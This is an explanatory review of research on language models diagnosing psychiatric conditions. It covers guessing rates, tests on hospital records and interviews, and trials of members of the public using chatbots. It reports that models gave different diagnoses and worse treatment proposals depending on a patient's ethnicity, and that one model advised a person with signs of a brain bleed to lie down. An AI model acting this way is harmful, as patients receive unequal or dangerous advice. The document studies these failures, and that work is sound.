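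The company calls this the hallucination rate. It varies enormously among current models:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Guessing rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4 |

The OpenAI figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November. OpenAI's models had already improved greatly by September, when Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's later 59% doesn't necessarily mean that it guesses more than GPT-6 Astra, because Artificial Analysis removed many easy questions from the test in October.

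A model can lower its guessing rate by declining questions it could have answered, so a low rate doesn't by itself show good judgement. Mistral similarly reduced its under-abstention by withholding diagnoses from most patients. Gemini 4 Carbon's published scores imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly. Claude Fable 5.1 answered up to 68% correctly, so Carbon may have declined some questions it could have answered, or it may have had less of the relevant knowledge.

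The missing information also differs. A factual question has an answer, and the model has to recognise that it doesn't know it. A model reading an insufficient psychiatric note may know every criterion in the manual, but it still has to notice that the note leaves out, for example, how long the symptoms have lasted. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% shows that a frontier model can usually avoid guessing at facts, which justifies testing Argon on incomplete patient notes but not yet trusting it with them.

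## Hospital records, clinicians and patients: evidence closer to use

*Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested three general-purpose models on the admission notes of 9,923 inpatients from six psychiatric centres in China, a much larger set of real records than MentalDx Bench or Safe-Psych. A different team built MentalDx Bench. For 71.7% of the patients, GPT-4 named exactly the diagnosis that the hospital recorded at discharge.

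A test on real admissions is closer to clinical care than a test on vignettes, but this score still measures only whether the model's diagnosis matches the one the hospital made after examining the patient. Other studies compare models with clinicians or observe people using them, and a few examine harms that accuracy scores cannot measure.

### Three older models and 9,923 admissions

Each note gave the patient's age, sex, main complaints, history and psychiatric examination, as the attending psychiatrist wrote them at admission. The team deleted the admission diagnosis and asked each model, in Chinese, for the most likely diagnosis. Pairs of psychiatrists then scored the answers without knowing which model had given them. An exact ICD-10 match earned 2 points, a close answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. GPT-4's answers were close for another 16.3% of patients and wrong for 12.0%.

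| Age | Patients | GPT-4, exact (%) | GPT-3.5, exact (%) | GLM-4-Plus, exact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 or under | 1,881 | 61.0 | 59.3 | 53.7 |
| 18–35 | 2,468 | 70.0 | 66.4 | 67.0 |
| 36–59 | 3,695 | 74.7 | 72.3 | 73.5 |
| 60 or over | 1,879 | 78.9 | 74.3 | 79.5 |
| All | 9,923 | 71.7 | 68.8 | 69.3 |

With so many patients, GPT-4's three-point lead over GPT-3.5 is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is surprisingly small for models a generation apart. One possible reason is that the psychiatrist had already done most of the diagnostic reasoning when writing the note, so even a weak model can complete the diagnosis.

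GPT-4 also matched the discharge diagnosis for 76% of the patients with mood or psychotic disorders. On MentalDx Bench, the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly diagnosed only 38% of such patients. The MentalDx script required an exact code, whereas here psychiatrists judged free-text answers, so the gap surely doesn't mean that GPT-4 is twice as good. The paper doesn't make clear how much detail, such as the severity of an episode, an exact match required.

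Accuracy rose with age, which the team suggests is because older patients have longer, steadier histories and fuller notes. The mix of disorders may matter as much. GPT-4 correctly diagnosed only 45% of the 635 patients with behavioural and emotional disorders that begin in childhood. If all of these patients were 17 or under, GPT-4's accuracy on adolescents without these disorders would be 69%, about the same as for young adults. On the same assumption, GLM-4-Plus, a Chinese model, would still be almost nine percentage points less accurate on those adolescents than on young adults.

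Accuracy did not differ significantly between the six centres for any of the three models, which is encouraging because hospitals write their notes differently. But the team ran the models in January 2025, when GPT-4 was almost two years old, and published a year later. The study tested no medical models, so it doesn't show how they compare with general-purpose ones.

### When the hospital supplies both the note and the answer

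A discharge diagnosis has one clear advantage over a label added later from the text, because hospital staff have observed the patient throughout the stay. A senior doctor with more than ten years' experience confirmed each diagnosis.

The disadvantage is that the same hospital made the diagnosis and wrote the note. A psychiatrist who suspects schizophrenia asks about hearing voices and writes down the replies, so the note can lead a reader to schizophrenia even after someone deletes the word. The 71.7% result is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 can reproduce a hospital's diagnoses, which would be useful for coding records, but weaker evidence that those diagnoses are right.

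The notes also mentioned medicines. Lithium suggests bipolar disorder, and clozapine suggests schizophrenia. Sun, Yu and colleagues reviewed a subset of cases and found nothing that consistently revealed the diagnosis, but they concede that mentions of these two drugs may have raised accuracy in some categories. Rerunning the models with the drug names masked would show how large the effect was.

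The study has no human comparison, but the team could have made one. They deleted an admission diagnosis from the notes. Scoring it against the discharge diagnosis would have shown how often the admitting psychiatrist, who had met the patient, was right at the same stage. GPT-4's 71.7% would look poor if psychiatrists matched the discharge diagnosis 90% of the time, but impressive if they matched it 72% of the time.

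In *Diagnosing schizophrenia spectrum disorders*, Raballo, Ravenda and Mira (2025) tested language models on two vignettes from an earlier study, in which only 33% of leading international psychiatrists had matched the reference diagnoses for both. The closed models and the large open-weight models matched both, while the small open-weight models mistook the subtler case for depression. Two cases are far too few to rank models against psychiatrists, and the vignettes were already public, so the models may have seen them in training.

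The Chinese team screened 12,819 admissions and excluded 2,896, or 23%, because the record was incomplete or the diagnosis unclear. GPT-4's exact matches amount to 56% of all the admissions screened, but that isn't an accuracy score, since many of the excluded patients had no clear diagnosis to match. A tool in daily use would be used on these patients too, and most models in Safe-Psych diagnosed such patients anyway.

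The study also illustrates the privacy problem. The team removed names and other identifiers, then sent the notes to outside companies' servers. A manual check of 500 notes found seven details that could still help identify someone. At that rate, the unchecked notes would have contained about 130 more, which strengthens the case for models that a hospital can run itself.

### Rating symptoms in three interviews

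*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on psychiatric interviews rather than on hospital notes, which are a psychiatrist's summary of such conversations. Psychiatrists in Germany interviewed a person trained to portray depression, mania and schizophrenia, spending about half an hour on each. The models and 108 clinicians then marked each of the 100 symptoms in the AMDP system, a checklist common in German-speaking psychiatry, as present, absent or not assessable. Three senior psychiatrists who teach the system agreed on the reference ratings.

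The 108 clinicians were mostly beginners. Seventy-seven were doctors in specialist training, 12 were psychologists, and half of those who reported their experience had worked in psychiatry for three years or less. They watched the full video, could consult the manual, and had to finish within 15 minutes of the video ending.

The models received only a transcript. In the main comparison, GPT-5.1 processed each transcript 30 times. There were ten passes, each with ten symptom definitions, and each pass was run three times so that the majority answer could be used.

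| Interview | GPT-5.1 (%) | Average clinician (%) | Range of clinicians (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 81 | 79 | 36–89 |
| Mania | 76 | 68 | 37–83 |
| Schizophrenia | 60 | 58 | 36–79 |
| All three | 72 | 68 | 36–89 |

Gemini 3 Pro also reached 72%. The four-point lead over the clinicians is about 12 of the 300 ratings, and GPT-5.1's advantage was not statistically significant in any of the interviews after correction for multiple tests. Lenz and colleagues chose GPT-5.1 after trying ten models in several configurations, and they acknowledge that this tends to overstate the chosen model's performance.

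The comparison also sets a majority vote of three runs against individual clinicians. If the clinicians vote too, the result reverses. Their most common answer was wrong on 69 of the 300 ratings, an accuracy of 77%, while GPT-5.1 was wrong on 84. (Between 39 and 53 clinicians rated each interview, so theirs was a much bigger vote.)

| Type of error | GPT-5.1 | Clinicians' most common answer |
|---|---|---|
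| Marked an unassessable symptom as present or absent | 33 | 44 |
| Marked an assessable symptom as "not assessable" | 37 | 5 |
| Confused present and absent | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 69 |

The idw press release *Study Provides Initial Evidence of AI's Potential in Psychopathological Assessment* describes clinicians as inferring too much from incomplete information and the model as withholding judgement more often. The counts only partly support this. GPT-5.1 did overuse "not assessable", but it also rated 33 symptoms that the experts considered impossible to assess, not far below the clinicians' 44.

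Part of the overuse comes from the missing video. A rater has to see the patient to judge nine of the symptoms, such as motor restlessness and blunted affect. GPT-5.1 marked these as not assessable in 17 of 27 ratings, which is reasonable for a system given only the words. In the schizophrenia interview, it got none of the nine right.

The 72% in this study can't be compared with the diagnostic accuracies in the benchmarks, because nobody in the study made a diagnosis. A psychiatrist making one starts from the symptoms but must also establish how long they have lasted, what happened in earlier episodes, and whether a drug or physical illness could explain them. A clinician could misjudge 20 symptoms and still recognise depression, or rate every symptom correctly and miss a manic episode five years earlier.

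Adding the symptom definitions to the prompt raised GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro from 70% to 72% and the small gpt-oss-20b from 40% to 54%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 67% to 62% and the open-weight Qwen3-Next-80B from 66% to 53%. With only three interviews, some of these changes may be noise. Diagnostic criteria in the prompt could in principle replace some medical training, but a hospital can't be certain that adding them will help.

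The team also simulated a second opinion. Pairs of clinicians disagreed on 35.5% of ratings, and picking one of their two ratings at random gave the right answer 41% to 46% of the time, depending on the interview. Using GPT-5.1's rating instead gave the right answer 69% of the time for depression, 71% for mania and 52% for schizophrenia. Board-certified clinicians did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on depression and mania and better on schizophrenia (59%), though only three of them rated the schizophrenia interview. The simulation assumes that clinicians always accept the model's answer.

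### Clinicians and models in simulated encounters

Skilled psychiatrists conducted the interviews that GPT-5.1 read. When models have to conduct the encounter themselves, at least some compare much less well with humans. *MentalHospital* (2026) tested 12 language models, eight experts and 14 medical trainees in a virtual hospital. The trainees beat Baichuan-M2, the strongest medical model tested, on all five objective measures, by an average of 27 percentage points, and the experts beat it by 37.

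The best models received higher subjective ratings than the experts for expressed empathy (2.16 against 1.22), diagnostic rigour (3.14 against 2.54) and appropriateness of treatment (3.48 against 2.96), but lower ratings for interviewing (3.72 against 4.25). A model can therefore write careful, warm answers but gather information less well than a clinician. A benchmark that supplies a finished record can't measure this difference.

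Averages can also hide a disorder that models rarely identify. In *Patterns vs. Patients*, the best models had a higher diagnostic average than the mental health professionals. But the models identified narcissistic personality disorder in only 1.5% of attempts, compared with 14% for the professionals. The study included just three such cases, so the exact rates are unreliable, but only two models recognised any of them.

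### What the pooled studies add

The meta-analysis by Leung and colleagues found little evidence from care as it happens. Of 29 studies on screening and diagnosis, 14 applied models to existing data, 13 used vignettes or other simulations, and two were prospective, meaning the researchers collected data while the model was in use. One prospective study tested a GPT-based depression screen, which agreed closely with clinicians' diagnoses and outperformed a standard questionnaire, but the sample was very small. The other used models to rate the mood of short written responses and track depression over time, which is closer to monitoring than to diagnosis.

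Only eight of the 29 studies reported figures similar enough to pool. The analysis of those eight combined depression, anxiety, PTSD and suicide risk because no single condition had enough studies for its own analysis.

| Model | Estimates pooled | Sensitivity (%) | Prediction interval (%) | Specificity (%) | Prediction interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 | 83 | 2–100 | 77 | 10–99 |
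| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 70 | 0–100 | 96 | 95–96 |
| GPT-3 | 5 | 61 | 10–96 | 94 | 87–96 |

GPT-4's pooled sensitivity is 83%, but the 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result of a new, similar study would probably fall, runs from 2% to 100%. A clinic that tried GPT-4 could therefore find that it detects nearly every case or almost none. The settings studied differ too much for the pooled figure to guide any one of them.

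GPT-3.5's specificity is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. The same analysis attributes about 82% of the variation among those four estimates to real differences between studies, which is hard to reconcile with an interval one percentage point wide. The table also doesn't show that GPT-4 raises more false alarms than GPT-3.5, because the estimates come from partly different studies with different patients.

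The reviewers checked the quality of all 66 studies in their wider review and found few serious flaws in how researchers had carried them out. Their main concern was whether the samples were representative. Of the 48 studies in the largest design group, 15 gave too little information to tell, and six had unrepresentative samples. Leung and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence on screening and diagnosis as low.

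The review excluded fine-tuned and specialised models, so it can't show whether medical models do better in practice. Most of the models it covers are several generations old.

### People using the answers

A correct answer helps only if the person using the model gives it the right information, receives the answer and acts on it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten medical scenarios, then named the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they normally would, which was mostly a search engine or a health website.

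When given the full scenario directly, the three models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did better than these users, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone were right about what to do 56.3% of the time, while people using them were right less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

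The transcripts show where the answers were lost:

- *People left things out.* In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the relevant information. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 66% to 73%, well below their results on the full text.
- *People couldn't pick out the right suggestion.* The models named 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were correct. In the participants' final lists, 39% were correct, hardly better than choosing from the models' suggestions at random.

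The models date from 2024, and current ones may ask better questions. But none of the ten scenarios was psychiatric, and psychiatric patients may find it even harder to supply the right facts, because someone in a manic episode may not see it as an illness and someone with paranoid delusions may not want to discuss them.

Common ways of testing without people failed to predict these results. Models sometimes scored over 80% on exam questions about the same conditions for which their users scored under 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on each scenario had no relationship to those of real people. Psychiatric studies that rely on simulated patients, such as *DIPSY* and the interviews built from MentalDx Bench records, may therefore produce rankings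 that don't hold for real patients.

The problem remains when the answers go to doctors instead. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better on diagnostic problems than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. This result is a reason to doubt simulations that assume clinicians always accept the model's second opinion.

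### The same symptoms in different patients

A model can have good average accuracy and still perform worse for some groups. The cleanest way to test for this is to change only the patient's demographic details. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave ten general-purpose models 1,152 vignettes that varied the patient's gender, ethnicity, age, income, English proficiency and place of residence. Half described clear anorexia nervosa, and half described weight loss and low appetite that could also come from depression.

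On the clear cases, the models diagnosed anorexia almost every time, whoever the patient was. On the ambiguous ones, the patient's ethnicity made a large difference:

| Patient described as | Diagnosed with depression (%) | Diagnosed with anorexia (%) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.8 | 25.4 |
| Black | 62 | 15.6 |
| Latine | 71 | 7.4 |

Models diagnosed Asian patients with anorexia in 46.4% of the ambiguous cases, the highest rate of any group. All ten models diagnosed depression more often in Black patients than in White patients.

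McCalla and colleagues write that Black patients were "over 6 times more likely" to receive a depression diagnosis, but six is the odds ratio. The share of Black patients who received that diagnosis was 2.5 times as high, still a very large difference for identical symptoms.

Clinicians tend to overlook anorexia in men, but the models diagnosed it more often in men (29.8%) than in women (17.5%), so they did not simply copy clinicians' known biases.

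No model diagnosed depression in any of the 720 answers about White women with ambiguous symptoms, although one model gave that diagnosis in 62% of all ambiguous cases. This result needs checking against the vignettes, which the team has published, because a pattern so absolute could come from a difference in the clinical text rather than from the models. The instruction to name a single diagnosis also exaggerates the effect, because it turns a slight preference for one of two plausible answers into a complete switch.

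MentalDx Bench left out records with ambiguous conclusions. If the contrast between clear and ambiguous cases holds up, these are the records most likely to reveal unequal treatment, so the benchmark could miss it.

A model can also be equally accurate across ethnic groups but make different errors for some of them. In another study, Pendse and colleagues altered 97 psychiatric training cases to suggest 39 demographic groups. GPT-4o named at least one correct diagnosis in 82.8% of cases, with no significant difference by ethnicity. But it added diagnoses that weren't in the reference in 70.3% of cases, and it gave some of these, including antisocial behaviour, only to patients of colour.

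*Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025) tested three general-purpose models and NewMes-15, a medical model built on Llama 3, on ten cases. The diagnoses changed little with the patient's race, but the models often proposed worse treatment when the text stated or implied that the patient was African American. NewMes-15 showed the most bias and Gemini the least. The study did not test Llama 3, so NewMes-15's bias may come from the base model, the medical training or both.

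*Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that a study of nine models and 1,000 emergency cases found similar effects. The models' recommendations, including those for mental health assessments, sometimes changed with the patient's background even when the clinical details were identical.

#### Differences in real interviews

Tests with invented patients can isolate the effect of a demographic label, but real groups also differ in how they talk and how often they are ill. In Zhu and colleagues' 555 interviews, all five models classified depression more accurately in men than in women. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 91% for men and 82% for women, and Llama 3 scored 89% and 72%. A lower base rate of depression among the men could explain part of the gap, so sensitivity and specificity for each sex would be more informative than accuracy.

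For anxiety, GPT-5 Mini was correct for 69% of White participants and 56% of non-White participants, while GPT-4.1 Mini was correct for 71% of each group. With only about 120 non-White participants and 20 such comparisons, one gap of this size could be due to chance. But a hospital could check for a similar gap among its own patients before choosing between two models with similar overall accuracy.

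The same study suggests another group that models may fail: people who cope well. When GPT-4.1 Mini missed anxiety or PTSD, its written explanation often mentioned the symptoms, along with the person's social support, coping or ability to function. It seems to have noticed the symptoms and then discounted them. (A model's explanation isn't a reliable account of how it reached its answer, as Zhu and colleagues point out.)

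### Missed suicide risk

Diagnostic accuracy doesn't measure whether a model detects suicide risk, because suicide risk is not a diagnosis. A model that correctly named recurrent depression but missed a sentence about the patient saving up pills would still earn full marks on MentalDx Bench.

There is little direct evidence on suicide risk. Eleven of the 66 studies in the review by Leung and colleagues dealt with suicide, and most of those used older models. In simulated conversations, models were slow to escalate and seldom referred people to crisis services. In other studies, some models overestimated the risk and others underestimated it, compared with professionals. Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 avoided giving direct answers to the most dangerous questions but couldn't consistently tell intermediate levels of risk apart. Models that estimated risk from hospital discharge summaries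 were only modestly better than chance at separating higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

Clinicians most need help with the intermediate levels of suicide risk, since almost anyone can recognise an explicit plan. A useful test would report how many high-risk patients the model missed and how many false alarms it raised, separately from its diagnoses. In an overall accuracy score, a missed suicide risk would count no more than a confusion between two kinds of anxiety disorder.

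### Asking the same question again

A model can also give different answers to the same question, partly because of a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. McCalla and colleagues gave eight models 192 of their vignettes at two very low temperatures, and the diagnoses agreed 97.5% of the time. Half of these vignettes were clear anorexia, which models almost never got wrong. If all the disagreements were on the ambiguous half, agreement there was about 95%. That is still high, but it is little evidence of how consistent consumer chatbots are, since they may run at higher temperatures.

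Small changes in wording can affect a model's advice more than chance does. In Bean and colleagues' study, two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, while the other was advised to lie down in a dark room. This example is extreme, but benchmarks that word each case only one way can't estimate how often such differences occur.

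Irrelevant details can have a similar effect. *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making* added a history of trauma to a case of obsessive-compulsive disorder. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude always chose the right diagnosis from a list. Llama chose PTSD 37.5% of the time, and only when the trauma was sexual. A hospital could check for this by rewording a few dozen of its own cases and counting how often the diagnosis changes.

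### What a regulator would need to see

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, held an advisory committee meeting on generative AI devices for mental health in November 2025. Under US law, whether software is a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. A company that sells a tool for diagnosing depression may therefore have to justify that use. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot can state that it isn't intended for diagnosis, as OpenAI does for its gpt-oss models, though people may still use it that way.

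Bean and colleagues recommend that developers and regulators make tests with real users a foundation for judging such systems before release. For a psychiatric tool, the test should depend on who will use it. If psychiatrists will use it, the study should compare their diagnoses with and without the tool, for patients an independent clinician has interviewed. If patients will use it alone, the study should recruit people who don't yet know whether they have a disorder and follow them long enough to learn whether those who needed care received it.
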